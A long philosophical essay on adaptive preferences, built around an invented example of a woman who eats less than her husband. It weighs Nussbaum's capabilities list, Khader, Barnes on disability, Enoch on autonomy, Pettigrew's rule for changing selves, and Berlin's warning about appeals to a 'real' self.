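Nussbaum thinks we should say directly which goods matter instead of trying to derive a standard from people's attitudes. Children stop wanting to fly like birds, and Nussbaum stopped wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. People who lived under feudalism didn't aspire to political equality. Elster's account of adaptation doesn't distinguish these cases, although few of us think adults should keep wanting to fly. According to Nussbaum, the difference is that people have a right to political equality but not to wings. Elster therefore needs a theory of justice and central goods, which he doesn't provide.

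Nussbaum's own theory lists ten central capabilities, meaning things that everyone should be able to do or be. They include living a life of normal length, being healthy and adequately nourished, being safe from violence, planning one's own life, having friends and self-respect, playing, and taking part in politics. When we choose basic political principles, we ignore a habitual preference for lacking one of these capabilities but count a preference for having one, even if it is just as habitual. We therefore no longer need to compare 6 with 8 or, as Dorsey would point out, ask whether a preference is adaptive, since hunger is bad for the woman however she came to accept it.

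Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, concedes that her list of capabilities includes things many women have not wanted for themselves. Part of her answer is that politics should aim to make people able to do these things, not require them to, so that someone with plenty of food, for example, may still choose to fast.

This makes the list easier to accept, but less useful for identifying distorted preferences. The woman would rather her husband had more than enough food than have enough herself, but she needn't want to be unable to eat properly. If the reform gave her a real opportunity to take an equal share and she kept declining it, she would have the capability, and the list wouldn't count against her preference. It does count against the custom that denies her the opportunity, and perhaps against the preference of anyone who wants the custom enforced. Nussbaum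 relies on this distinction when she discusses Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan who wanted a traditional life and regretted giving up the veil, but vehemently opposed the state making all women wear it.

We could avoid imposing a list by letting people choose which capabilities matter to them. Sen has never endorsed a definite list, and according to LibreTexts, the capability approach sometimes amounts to the view that wellbeing is the fulfilment of desires. But if the woman chose her own list, she might leave off the things she had learned to do without.

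Nussbaum defends a fixed list mainly by appealing to an intuitive idea of a life worthy of human dignity, which she tests against our other moral judgements. She gives desire a supporting role. She revised the list after cross-cultural academic discussions and meetings of women's groups that were meant to be free from hierarchy and intimidation. She also argues that people who gain the capabilities don't want to lose them. Women who have learned to read are delighted that they can, and the women of Andhra Pradesh wouldn't choose to live as they did before the government programme. She says nobody could plausibly tell such stories in reverse.

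The fact that people don't want to go back is weak evidence by itself. The woman in our example wouldn't want to go back after the reform, but that follows from the 2 and the 8, and a thoroughly indoctrinated woman wouldn't want her old discontent back either. The evidence would be stronger if people who lost these capabilities went on missing them. If everyone came to prefer whatever they had, a family that lost its clean water should soon stop wanting it. Nussbaum's stories are mostly about women who gained capabilities, so we can learn little about this from them. We also can't check this for literacy, because nobody can unlearn how to read.

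Nussbaum sees that any regime could defend itself in this way by pointing to desires it had formed. She admits that this would be a powerful objection if people's desires were entirely adaptive. She answers that culture can weaken desires for things like food, health and security but can't remove them. This is plausible for food but less obvious for political participation, which many people seem happy to avoid even when they have every opportunity to take part.

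### Khader's definition

Khader includes welfare in her definition of an adaptive preference. According to the review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she counts a preference as adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't favour basic flourishing, and we believe she might give it up if she examined it and experienced better conditions. Khader thinks a vague and minimal idea of flourishing is enough to begin with. Outsiders and the people they want to help can then work out together what it requires in a particular place.

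The underfed woman's preference meets the first two conditions, but whether it meets the third is less clear. Khader holds that people with adaptive preferences usually still seek their own good in other respects, so an outsider can often appeal to those. That makes the third condition useful to an aid worker. But suppose two women starve themselves for the same reason, and we know that one might change her mind and the other never would. By this definition only the first has an adaptive preference, although the second seems worse off. Khader acknowledges that people who really don't prefer flourishing are the difficult cases for her approach.

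The second condition, that the preference was formed in bad conditions, may be too broad. Khader avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances. Suppose a girl from a poor village takes up climbing cliffs without a rope, for the same thrill that attracts rich climbers. Her preference endangers her basic flourishing, she formed it in bad conditions, and she might lose it after a year in a safer and more comfortable place. Khader's definition seems to count it as adaptive, although poverty had nothing to do with it.

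Khader also describes mistakes that outsiders make when they apply a standard of flourishing, such as overlooking that a person is giving up one part of flourishing to protect another. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection rather than anger the husband she depends on for income and physical safety. The reviewer finds the example odd, since the woman may be choosing the less immediate of two dangers, and suggests that in such cases the fault lies in the available choices rather than the preference. The underfed woman may also be protecting her place in the family. We can judge from a minimal idea of flourishing that hunger and exclusion are both bad, but not how much hunger is worth enduring to avoid exclusion.

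Outsiders may also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for a failure to live well, which Khader calls "confusing difference with deprivation".

### Disability

Many disabled people say they are content and wouldn't choose to lose their disability. Others often reply that they have merely adapted to it. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that this reply assumes that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute.

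A gay man may be glad to be gay, although he couldn't have chosen otherwise and his society makes his life harder because of it. His preference looks much like that of a deaf woman who is glad to be deaf. People who call only her preference adaptive must already believe that deafness is bad for people and that being gay isn't, so they can't use the label to justify ignoring what she says about being deaf.

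Barnes doesn't infer that disabled people are always right about their lives. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she argues that physical disability doesn't by itself make a person worse off. It can deprive people of particular goods, as deafness deprives them of music, and prejudice and inaccessible buildings can make their lives worse. But most lives lack some goods, and a disability may also bring other goods.

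Her argument is a serious challenge to objective lists, because whoever writes a list may write common prejudices into it. Nussbaum's list includes being able to use the senses. Read literally, it implies that every blind or deaf person lacks a central good, however well she says her life is going. We might be treating the underfed woman the same way, by assuming her life is bad and then explaining away her contentment.

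In her case, however, we can point to harms that she recognises elsewhere. Severe undernourishment makes people weak and prone to infection, and she would be alarmed to see either in her son. If she would count weakness as bad for him, we can ask why it isn't bad for her, without assuming that her way of life is inferior. A critic of the deaf woman can often point only to her deafness and how other people treat it. This contrast doesn't settle every case, because some disabilities cause pain or shorten life, and a disabled person may say that these effects are bad for her and still be glad of the life she has.

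We can also word the list more broadly. If it includes communicating, learning and enjoying beautiful things instead of using the senses, a deaf woman who lives among people who sign may lack nothing on it. But broad wording can be too lenient. If the item is self-respect, the underfed woman's in-laws may say that a wife in their village respects herself by serving her family well. They would find it harder to make a similar argument about nourishment, because eating too little leaves a person undernourished whatever the local customs are.

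### Bad for her then, good for her now

Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person at one time and bad for her at another, which raises another difficulty for a standard of welfare. At forty, the underfed woman has built her friendships, skills and pride around serving her family. She now scores the old life at 6 and the reformed life at 5, so by her present preferences the old life is better for her. At eighteen, she could still have become either the woman who scores the old life at 6 or the woman who scores the reformed life at 8. On Terlazzo's view, we can say that becoming the second woman would have been better for her, even if it is now too late for the reformed life to suit her better. But a preference-satisfaction theorist who says this is again comparing 6 with 8, which requires a common scale that rankings don't provide.

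Terlazzo maintains that her conclusion holds for all the most plausible accounts of welfare, including objective ones. Her case is strongest for goods that benefit a person only if she engages with them. Independence may do little for a woman of forty who finds it lonely and has no use for it, though it would have been good for her at eighteen. The case is weaker for food, since too little damages her health at either age. Terlazzo also insists that we must still combat the injustice that produces such preferences. Even if the woman's adaptation is now good for her, that does not justify raising her daughter in the same way.

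### A minimal list

Perhaps we should apply a standard of welfare only to the clearest cases. A minimal list might include enough food, basic health and freedom from violence, and leave out contested goods such as independence or a career. People of very different cultures and religions want the goods on this list, at least for those they love, so someone can use it without claiming that her own culture has the right view of how to live.

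Wide agreement doesn't prove that the list is right, however, since people in many cultures have agreed that disability is a misfortune and that wives should obey their husbands. Nussbaum therefore gives weight only to agreement among people who are informed, secure and treated as equals. But deciding who meets these conditions requires values very close to those on the list, as she openly accepts, so a woman who thinks obedience more important than equality can fairly complain that the test is biased against her. She has less reason to object to including food and health, which she already values for her children. An outsider could be right about her health and still not treat her with respect.

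Even an uncontroversial list shows only what is bad for her. A mother who gives her child a kidney prefers something bad for her own health, but few people would call her preference distorted. The underfed woman may likewise agree that hunger harms her and still think it worthwhile. The list can help here because it also applies to her husband. The kidney may save the child's life, whereas a third helping does almost nothing for a man who has already eaten enough. If the woman goes short to benefit him, she can see for herself that her sacrifice achieves very little. But if she goes short because she thinks a wife owes it to her husband, she may not care how little he gains.

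## How can a rational person revise a preference that she endorses?

Suppose the underfed woman begins to wonder whether she is right to prefer eating less than she needs. An outsider's list of what is good for people won't help her, because she has no reason yet to accept one. She learned many of her own beliefs and values from the custom she is questioning, so relying on all of them may only confirm her preference. But she can't set them all aside, because then she would have nothing to judge it by.

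### The wrong kind of reason

If her preference is adaptive, we should be able to say what went wrong when she acquired it. Enoch uses Derek Parfit's distinction between object-given reasons for wanting something, which lie in the thing itself, and state-given reasons, which lie in the benefits of wanting it. If someone offers you a lot of money to want a saucer of mud, you have a state-given reason to want it, but the mud is no more desirable than before.

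Enoch thinks that people with adaptive preferences have often responded to state-given reasons when they needed object-given ones. The woman suffers less if she doesn't long for an equal share, which gives her a reason to stop longing for it if she can, but doesn't affect whether an equal share is worth having.

Enoch calls such preferences irrational in one respect, but they may still be sensible overall, just as it might be sensible to accept money for learning to want mud. He suggests that the teenager who talks herself into preferring philosophy to composing may deserve some criticism, because she could have lived with the thought that composing would have been better. A wife in a polygamous Mormon marriage may deserve no criticism if she is unable to live with the thought that her marriage is oppressive.

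The diagnosis is harder to state if things are desirable only because people prefer them. On that view, the woman's only reason to prefer an equal share was that she already did, so she can't have overlooked some other reason when she stopped. Enoch replies that his diagnosis is plausible enough to count against the view. He adds that even if the view is right, perhaps only basic preferences make things desirable, in which case the diagnosis still applies to preferences that depend on other preferences. If the woman takes a smaller share to keep her family strong, for example, we can ask whether doing so keeps them strong. Enoch believes that a revised diagnosis would cover basic preferences too, but he doesn't supply one, and a committed preference-satisfaction theorist need not accept that claim until he does.

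Even if Enoch is right, the woman can't easily tell whether his diagnosis applies to her. As far as she knows, she goes without enough food because a good wife puts her husband first, which looks like an object-given reason. She also can't correct the mistake by adopting whichever preference would make her happiest. A reformer who tells her that she would be happier if she wanted an equal share gives her another state-given reason. She needs to learn something about the two ways of sharing food, or about whether her preference depends on what they are like.

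### Checking beliefs

The easiest place for her to start is with mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that men need twice as much food as women. Correcting one gives her an object-given reason to change her preference without having to doubt any of her values.

But the preference may survive. Suppose she gives up the idea that men need twice as much food, and then starts to think that women feel hunger less. When she sees that this is false too, she decides that a full stomach makes women lazy. Any of these beliefs could be an honest mistake, but a preference that outlasts all of them probably didn't depend on them. She may suspect that she holds such beliefs because they make her preference easier to live with.

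She then has a different reason to doubt her preference. She might have preferred getting less no matter what an equal share was like. As with the fox's opinion of the grapes, this possibility gives her less reason to trust her preference but doesn't show that it is wrong.

Realizing that she wants something only because of how she grew up is not enough reason for her to want the opposite. She may have a cousin in the city whose family shared food equally, and who would have wanted an equal share whatever having one was like. If so, the cousin's confidence is no better evidence than her own.

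Doubting a preference is also harder than doubting a belief, because she has to act before she has settled the doubt. The fox can leave open whether the grapes are sour, but the woman has to divide the rice tonight. If she keeps to the custom while she decides, she may keep to it for the rest of her life. If her family allowed it, a month of equal shares would be a better experiment, because she could easily return to the custom, whereas she might never recover from years of poor nutrition.

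### When her preference conflicts with her other values

Learning that a preference is insensitive to its object can also help her resolve a conflict between her attitudes. Suppose she is proud of eating last but doesn't want her daughter to do the same. She can't tell from the conflict alone which attitude to give up, but she can ask what each one responds to.

Suppose her husband falls ill and can't finish his usual third helping. If she eats it herself, she was probably eating less so that he could have more. If she gives it to the hens and stays hungry, that can't have been her only reason. Her concern for her daughter, by contrast, depends on how the girl is doing. She serves her daughter more when the girl is growing fast and less when the girl has an upset stomach. She therefore has some reason to trust what she wants for her daughter over her pride in eating last.

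Such insensitivity isn't always a fault. Someone can keep a promise to a dead friend without constantly asking what good it does. The woman might say that she eats last to honour her husband, whether or not he needs the food. She could then ask whether she would want her son to honour his wife by going hungry, and if not, why honour requires hunger only of women. She may have an answer, or she may even decide that her daughter ought to eat last after all, which would make her preferences more consistent but extend the custom to another person. Looking for conflicts can lead her to change her mind, but not necessarily to reject the custom.

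### Looking again

People can also change their minds by paying closer attention to something they already know. In Iris Murdoch's example, a mother-in-law, M, needs no new facts to rethink her view of her son's wife, D. M always behaves well towards D, and Murdoch lets us suppose that D has emigrated or died, so M has only her memories. M admits to herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Pettigrew emphasises in his essay for the Blog of the APA that M changes her mind through prolonged attention to these memories.

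M's jealousy might have made her dislike any woman her son married, so she has reason to distrust her first opinion of D. She thinks about D again instead of simply inferring that D must be delightful. If D really is cheerful and spontaneous, M now likes her for object-given reasons. Enoch allows for something similar when he says, crediting Elijah Millgram, that people may rationally change a preference when they shift their attention among several desirable things.

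The underfed woman could pay the same kind of attention to an ordinary dinner. She has always thought of the third helping as a gift to her husband. If she watches him eat it, she may notice that he doesn't look up, and that he would eat whatever was in the pot. Or she may notice that he saves the best piece for their son, and think better of him.

Murdoch grants that some people would say M was deluding herself, and asks us to imagine a case in which she isn't. The woman can't just assume this about herself, but she can consider whether her new opinion makes her life easier or harder. People adapt because it spares them pain, so adaptation is a poor explanation of a change that makes life more painful. M, for example, gives up an opinion that suited her jealousy. If the woman comes to see her small portion as an insult while she still has to live on it, she probably hasn't done so for comfort.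 Holt, Pettigrew's reluctant parent, has less of this reassurance, because Holt came to enjoy being a parent when continuing to dislike it would have been miserable.

This is only a rough guide, since a change that makes life easier may also be a discovery. Holt, for example, may have been wrong about imaginative games. A painful opinion can also have rewards, such as the company of people who share it.

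### Comparing experiences

Consciousness-raising groups offered such company. Feminists in the United States began forming them in the late 1960s. A few women would meet, choose a question, take turns answering it from their own experience, and then look for what their answers had in common. One New York group asked its members whether they would rather have a boy, a girl or no children, and what happened in their relationships when the man earned less than they did. Many women discovered that others had the same troubles they had blamed on their own marriages or characters.

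A group of this kind could help the underfed woman in several ways. If each of six wives believes that her husband is unusually hungry, they can see that most of them must be wrong. If all six give the same justification for eating last, although one husband cuts stone all day and another sits for most of it, they may suspect that it has little to do with their husbands' needs. A woman who hears a neighbour admit to being hungry may also realise that she is hungry herself, or feel able to say so for the first time.

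But groups can also pressure people. If the others are warm when the woman complains and go quiet when she says she likes serving her husband, she has a state-given reason to feel aggrieved, and her complaints might be no more reliable than her earlier contentment. We should trust the group more if a member could decide that she still wanted a traditional marriage and remain welcome. That wouldn't show that anyone had reached the right conclusion, but it would make it less likely that they had all reached theirs to please one another.

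### Aspiration

A woman who endorses her preference may not want to join such a group or think harder about dinner. If Babbitt is right, the woman may not see herself as someone whose flourishing matters, so information about a better life may not motivate her. It is then hard to see what reason she could have to begin revising her preference.

The philosopher Agnes Callard offers an answer in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), using the example of someone who sets out to appreciate classical music. The music's value can't be her reason in the usual way, because she doesn't fully appreciate it yet. If she wanted to impress her friends, she would only need to seem to appreciate it. Callard thinks the learner can act on a "proleptic reason". The learner has some inkling of the music's value, knows that her grasp of it is defective, and wants to improve it. She can explain part of her reason now, but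 will understand the rest only if she succeeds.

Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of the same name, Thomason explains that aspiration takes time and that a dramatic decision to go ahead is only one moment in it. Aspiration also differs from character planning, because the aspirant is still finding out what she is aiming at, whereas Elster's would-be traveller knows exactly what he wants to want when he takes up gardening, and why.

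Suppose the underfed woman admires a schoolteacher who eats with her husband and argues with him as an equal. The woman can't say what is good about this, and part of her disapproves. But she would like to be stronger, so she starts eating a little more, and she suspects that the teacher's way of living is good in other ways too. She can sensibly act on that suspicion before she can defend it.

Callard thinks such cases refute a common view that a person has reason to do only what follows, by correct reasoning, from desires she already has. She argues that learning to value something new can't consist in satisfying the values one already has. If Callard is right, the woman may have a reason to try the teacher's way of living that Railton's adviser would overlook, because the adviser starts from the woman's existing motives.

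But Callard doesn't tell the woman what to aspire to. In *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything (Ep. 38)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018), she says she has no theory of which end states are worthwhile. She also says aspirants make many mistakes because they learn by imitation and don't really know what they are doing. She and her interviewer, Tyler Cowen, discuss Lila in Elena Ferrante's *My Brilliant Friend*, who marries partly to take control of her life and ends up with a husband who beats and rapes her. Callard accepts both that Lila was aspiring and that the marriage was a mistake.

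The underfed woman may also have acquired her values by aspiring. As a young bride, she may have seen something fine in her mother-in-law's devotion, been unable to feel it herself, and practised until she could. On Callard's account, that seems as rational as learning to love music. The woman therefore needs some way to decide whether to aspire to the teacher's life or keep to the life she worked to value.

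### Weighing present and later preferences

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a rule for choices that may change what we value. He compares a person to a corporation made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. The present self chooses on behalf of them all and gives each self a weight. She scores each option by the weighted average of how much each self would value the resulting life, using the values that self would have if she chose that option.

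We can apply this to the invented scores from the discussion of welfare. The woman's present preferences give her old life 6 and the reformed life 5. After the reform, her new preferences would give the reformed life 8. Let w be the weight on her present preferences and 1 − w the weight on her later ones, leaving her past selves aside for now. If she refuses the reform, her preferences won't change, so her old life scores 6 whatever the weights. If she accepts it, the average is

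5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w.

This is more than 6 if w is less than two thirds. Pettigrew's formula gives the same result. He derives it for Aneri, a woman choosing between conservation work, which suits her present values, and a police career, which would change them. Let m be the present value of the option that would change her, k its later value, and n the value of the option that would leave her as she is. She should choose to change only if her later self has a weight above (n − m)/(k − m). For the underfed woman, this threshold is (6 − 5)/(8 − 5), or one third.

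This assumes she is certain that her preferences will change. Suppose instead that they will change with probability p, and that otherwise she will go on scoring the reformed life at 5. Accepting the reform is then worth 5 + 3p(1 − w), which is more than 6 only if p(1 − w) is more than one third. If she weights her present and later preferences equally, she must be more than two-thirds sure that she will come to like her new life. Pettigrew's rule uses her present estimate of p, and a woman who has never met a wife who eats with her husband may greatly underestimate it.

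Pettigrew's rule also works only if her present and later scores are on a common scale. If we halved the later scores, accepting the reform could never be worth more than 5, and she would do better to refuse it whatever the weights.

It is also unclear how she should choose w. Pettigrew raises what he calls the Stoic objection to giving every self the same weight. Suppose someone can either make an oppressive society slightly less oppressive or learn to value it as it is. If she would come to value it highly enough, equal weights would favour learning to value it. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values, and perhaps none to a future self who has come to value the oppression around her.

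Giving less weight to distant values doesn't protect the underfed woman. Her in-laws' sermons would raise her score for her old life from 6 to 10. If they left her score for the reformed life at 5, her later values would be 4 points from her present ones on the ordinary geometrical measure of distance, which Pettigrew favours. The reform would lower her score for the old life by 4 and raise that for the reformed life by 3, putting her later values √(4² + 3²) = 5 points away. If closer values get more weight and nothing else differs, the indoctrinated self gets more weight than the reformed one and also values her life more highly. Under this rule, she should choose the sermons over the reform.

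We could avoid this by giving no weight to any self who values her own oppression. But the woman's present self may already do so, and Pettigrew leaves the decision to her. She would have to disqualify herself because of a moral judgement she doesn't share. However, Pettigrew thinks that past selves may deserve some weight if they made sacrifices that benefit the present one. At eighteen the woman still wanted an equal share, and she went hungry to earn the place in the family that she now enjoys. If that sacrifice gives her younger self some weight, her earlier preference counts in favour of the reform.

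### Being glad afterwards

Pettigrew argues that even if the woman expects to be glad she accepted the reform, that doesn't settle whether she should accept it. She would be glad because, with her new preferences, she would score the reformed life at 8 and her old life at only 2. But if she refused the reform, she would keep her present preferences and score her old life at 6. Pettigrew's rule therefore compares her later 8 with that 6, also takes account of her present scores, and never uses the 2 to value either choice.

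Pettigrew gives an example in which being glad is clearly not enough. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but if she waits three months, there is no such risk. Once she had the first child, she would love that child and wouldn't wish for a different one, but she should still wait. Regret isn't decisive either. If Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, writes her novel, writing it will raise her standards and she will wish she hadn't written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

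Another problem is that the woman might approve of the reform only because it changed her values. In a later paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses the same worry, which L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had raised about interventions that people judge legitimate afterwards.

Her approval could still be good evidence if she would have regretted the change had it turned out badly. Suppose that after a year she has more energy and enjoys deciding how to spend money, but dislikes the quarrels and misses feeling needed. She could go back to eating last without being punished, but she doesn't want to. Her approval then depends on how her new life has turned out, and she can still notice what is bad about it. That makes her approval better evidence than contentment she would feel whatever happened.

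However, she judges even these details with values that may have changed during the year. Perhaps she minds the quarrels less because her new friends admire women who stand up to their husbands. She can examine that preference too, by asking whether she would still have it without their admiration. She can examine any of her values this way, but she has to use other values to do it, so she can't examine them all at once.

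The same applies if she refuses the reform. At sixty she may be glad she refused and describe many satisfactions in serving her family. But her gladness is no evidence that she was right to refuse if she would have been just as glad however badly those years had gone.

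## When may others act on the judgment that someone's preferences are distorted?

If the underfed woman never changes her mind, her husband still has to decide whether to accept the food she passes him, and an official may have to decide whether to step in. Being sure that her preference is distorted doesn't by itself entitle them to ignore it, because a person can have the right to make a bad decision.

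### Mill and the Mormon wives

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill condemned Mormon polygamy and thought it violated the principle of liberty, since it bound women and freed men from any matching duty to them. Yet he opposed suppressing it by force, because the women entered it as voluntarily as other women entered other kinds of marriage. He opposed outside interference only as long as the Mormons let dissatisfied people leave and the wives didn't ask for help. Anyone who objected could send missionaries to argue against the practice.

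Enoch calls this a disturbing and rare failure on Mill's part, because Mill treats the women's consent as settling the matter and doesn't ask what shaped their wills. Sometimes people's consent to their own oppression only shows how deep the oppression is. Enoch doesn't claim that Mill reached the wrong conclusion, since he finds it very hard to say whether a state should intervene in such cases.

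Enoch mentions several kinder readings of Mill's remark. Mill may have meant that ordinary Christian marriage was hardly more voluntary, which would make the remark an attack on his readers' marriages. He may have meant that, in an unjust society, becoming one of several wives could be a woman's best option. Or, as Amy Schuster suggested to Enoch, he may have been trying to reason with the Mormon women themselves. Mill's conditions also count in his favour, because he would hardly have needed them if he thought consent was enough. But they do least for the wives whose preferences have adapted most, because a woman who has never seen another kind of marriage may not think of leaving or asking for help.

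Even if a woman does choose her best option, Enoch thinks she consents only to taking it over the alternatives. Someone who would rather be a third wife than stay single consents to the marriage over single life, but not to having only those two options. An outsider who banned the marriage and offered nothing better would harm her further. But the men who run her community can't justify limiting her options by pointing out that she chose one of them.

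### A preference that isn't hers, a decision that is

Enoch holds that a preference shaped by injustice is less than fully the person's own, which makes consent based on it more doubtful. Suppose the teenager who gave up composing now prefers philosophy and lets you take her musical instruments. If she gave up because she lacked the talent, you aren't a thief, and she would have grounds to complain if the state stopped you. But if she gave up because someone lied to her about her talent, Enoch thinks her permission may lack the full force of consent, even if you had nothing to do with the lie. You may not be to blame, since you couldn't have known about it.

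Even then, others can't overrule her freely. The reason depends on both of Enoch's senses of autonomy: nonalienation, or living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, or having the final say. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt, even though he understands the risk and insists. Her refusal doesn't alienate him from his deep commitments, because salt has nothing to do with them. But it does violate his sovereignty, because what he eats is his decision.

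The two values also differ when a person can't speak for herself. If an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion and would have agreed to it, Enoch thinks doctors can give it without going against her commitments. If she is a devout Christian Scientist, whose religion rejects such treatment, they have some reason to hold back, because she would have refused. But once a patient is awake and has decided, what she would have said under other conditions can't replace her actual decision.

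Suppose the underfed woman collapses and a nurse can put her on a drip. She would have refused, because she would rather spend the fee on her husband's meals. While she is unconscious, the nurse can consider only what her commitments require, and on Enoch's view the commitments that injustice gave her carry less weight. The nurse should probably go ahead. If the woman then wakes up and asks the nurse to remove the drip, her preference is no more her own than before, but to continue the treatment the nurse would now have to overrule a decision she has actually made.

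Enoch concludes that if injustice shaped a person's preference, the usual autonomy-based reason to leave her choice alone weakens and may disappear. He calls this conclusion dangerous. He doubts that we respect her by accepting choices her oppressors implanted in her. But that doesn't give us a reason to interfere. Interference often fails or does other damage. It can be hard to tell an adapted preference from a sensible bargain, and people who disagree deeply about justice may need to compromise to live together. Enoch also accepts that disregarding a Mormon woman's decision to marry seems to violate her sovereignty.

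How much this protects her depends on why sovereignty matters, which Enoch leaves open. If having the final say is valuable only because people usually use it to live by their own commitments, it would matter least when someone's commitments aren't really hers, and the practical difficulties would be the woman's main protection. But the salt example suggests that sovereignty matters in its own right, since the father has a complaint even though he has no deep commitment at stake. The underfed woman would have a similar complaint, perhaps a more serious one, since she gets to make few other decisions.

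### Taking her food and stopping her from giving it

These points about consent and sovereignty suggest that the husband can wrong her by accepting her food, even though an official would also wrong her by preventing the gift. The husband knows that she is hungry, that custom taught her to offer, and that he has had enough. He loses almost nothing by saying no. She has a right to decide what to do with her food, but not a right to have him eat it, so he doesn't violate her sovereignty by declining. An official would have to supervise her meals to stop her from offering.

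We already judge some ordinary favours this way. It can be shabby to borrow money from a friend who can't say no to anyone, but few of us would want the police to stop the loan.

Refusing to help someone is also different from interfering with them. Enoch thinks we often have reason to help a friend with a somewhat ill-conceived project, because it is his life, but less reason if he decided to pursue it because of injustices against him. If the woman asks a neighbour to help her hide her fainting spells from the health visitor, the neighbour can refuse without taking any decision away from her.

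The woman's final say has limits too. If she serves her daughter less than her son, she is deciding about someone else's health, so a health visitor who insists that the girl eat properly isn't overruling her about her own life. A law against punishing wives who take an equal share wouldn't overrule her either. It would restrict her husband and in-laws and give her more control. But a law against a husband accepting food from his wife would restrict them both, since she could no longer give him hers.

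### The "real" self

Someone who overrules another person may claim to be carrying out her real wishes. Enoch discusses a composer whose score seems to contain a mistake. If she insists that the score is correct, we might still change it and even say we are being loyal to her deep commitments, but we can't plausibly say we are respecting her sovereignty.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned about the political version of this claim in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. People who struggle with cravings naturally think of themselves as divided, with a rational self that ought to be in charge. Someone else may then claim to know what a person's rational self wants, perhaps by identifying that self with the will of a nation or a class. This lets him say that forcing her to do what she supposedly wants isn't coercion, since she is only obeying herself.

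Berlin accepted that we may sometimes coerce people for a goal they would want if they were more enlightened, such as public health. He objected to the further claim that they already want it, which he called a "monstrous impersonation". Suppose an official forces the underfed woman to eat. If he tells her that hunger is killing her and that her life matters more than her decision, he admits that he is overruling her and has to justify it. If he says instead that her real self wants the food, he seems to have nothing to justify, and he can dismiss her protests as coming from the wrong self.

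Theories of idealised preferences needn't claim that the woman has already agreed to what would be good for her. Someone can accept that Railton's adviser is right about what would be good for her without treating the advice as her consent. But these theories do supply the idea of a better-informed self whose wishes differ from hers, and Berlin feared that others would exploit that idea.

The best-known historical case is the Marxist vanguard party. In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), Lenin argued that workers left to themselves would seek only better wages and laws, so educated people organised in a revolutionary party had to bring them socialist ideas from outside. Lukács, who compared workers' actual thoughts with those they would have if they fully understood their class position, later attributed the latter to the party. On this view, workers' disagreement with the party was evidence that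 they needed its guidance.

Lenin's Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the votes for Russia's Constituent Assembly in November 1917, and in January they dissolved it after a single session. At the party congress of March 1921, Trotsky defended the party's right to maintain its dictatorship even when this clashed with the passing moods of the workers. That same month the government crushed a revolt at the Kronstadt naval base, where sailors had demanded free elections to the soviets, the workers' councils in whose name the government ruled.

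The Bolsheviks were also fighting a civil war and wanted to keep power, so we can't attribute all this to a theory about workers' minds. Rosa Luxemburg also wanted workers to become conscious of their position as a class, but she wrote in 1904 that the mistakes of a real workers' movement were worth more than the infallibility of the best central committee. The party's claim to know better was especially dangerous because workers couldn't vote the party out, and it could explain away their objections.

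### Asking her

Serene Khader argues that outsiders who suspect a preference is adaptive should ask the person about it and deliberate with them. An aid worker who meets the underfed woman would ask her what she gains by eating last, what would happen if she stopped, and what she would like to change. They would then work out together whether anything is wrong and what might help, and each could correct the other.

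This should expose several of the mistakes that Khader lists. One is to look for the problem in a woman's mind when it lies in her surroundings. A woman who never visits the clinic may place little value on her health, or she may have no bus to take her there. Her answers may also show that she is protecting her place in the family, or that outsiders have mistaken difference for deprivation. For example, outsiders who see women eating after the men may assume that the women go hungry, although in some households the cook sets aside just as much food for them.

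*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but proposes replacing the word "preferences" with four terms: beliefs, choices, desires and values. The distinction helps an aid worker avoid inappropriate interventions and see what someone would lose by changing. If the woman has a false belief about iron, she can give it up and lose almost nothing. If she values being a wife who eats last, she may lose much of her pride and some of her friends by giving that up. If she has only chosen the best of her options, there may be nothing about her to change.

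Deliberation has its own difficulties. The aid worker may control money or food that the woman needs, which gives the woman a motive to say whatever will please the aid worker. The woman may also not speak freely if her mother-in-law is in the room. An aid worker who keeps returning until the woman agrees is only wearing her down. If the woman has answered every question and still wants to eat last, the aid worker must either respect her decision or overrule it, and more conversation won't settle which is right.

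### Respecting someone you think is wrong

A state can also fail to respect people without forcing them to do anything. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of respect that a state owes its citizens. "Primary recognition respect" requires the state to let them live by their own convictions. "Secondary recognition respect" also requires it to treat them as authorities on their own good, whose ideas about how to live deserve to be taken seriously, at least in their own lives.

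Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's account shows the first kind, because under it governments should provide opportunities that people may decline. But if a state endorses her list as an account of what makes a life fully human, it tells citizens who reject an item that they don't understand what makes their own lives human, and so divides citizens into those it trusts to judge their own good and those it doesn't. Terlazzo doesn't object to every law that some people dislike. The American Constitution gives each state two senators, for example, which is only a rule for people who have to share a political system. The Declaration of Independence, by contrast, presents human equality as a self-evident truth, and so implies that those who deny it have false moral beliefs.

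Nussbaum later tried to avoid such claims. Following John Rawls, she presented her list of capabilities as something that people with very different religions and philosophies could accept for political purposes. Terlazzo replies that Nussbaum still describes the capabilities as part of a fully human life, which is more than a political claim. Telling a citizen that she is wrong about only one thing doesn't help much if that thing is central to how she wants to live. Terlazzo thinks the same criticism applies to Khader, who also relies on a view of the human good.

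The objection is strong against officials who tell the underfed woman that she has misunderstood her own life. But by Terlazzo's standard, even publicly declaring that women are equal to men disrespects those who sincerely deny it. A state that refused to declare this might fail the women who most need its support. Terlazzo allows that a state's duty to show this kind of respect may sometimes give way to its duties to other citizens.

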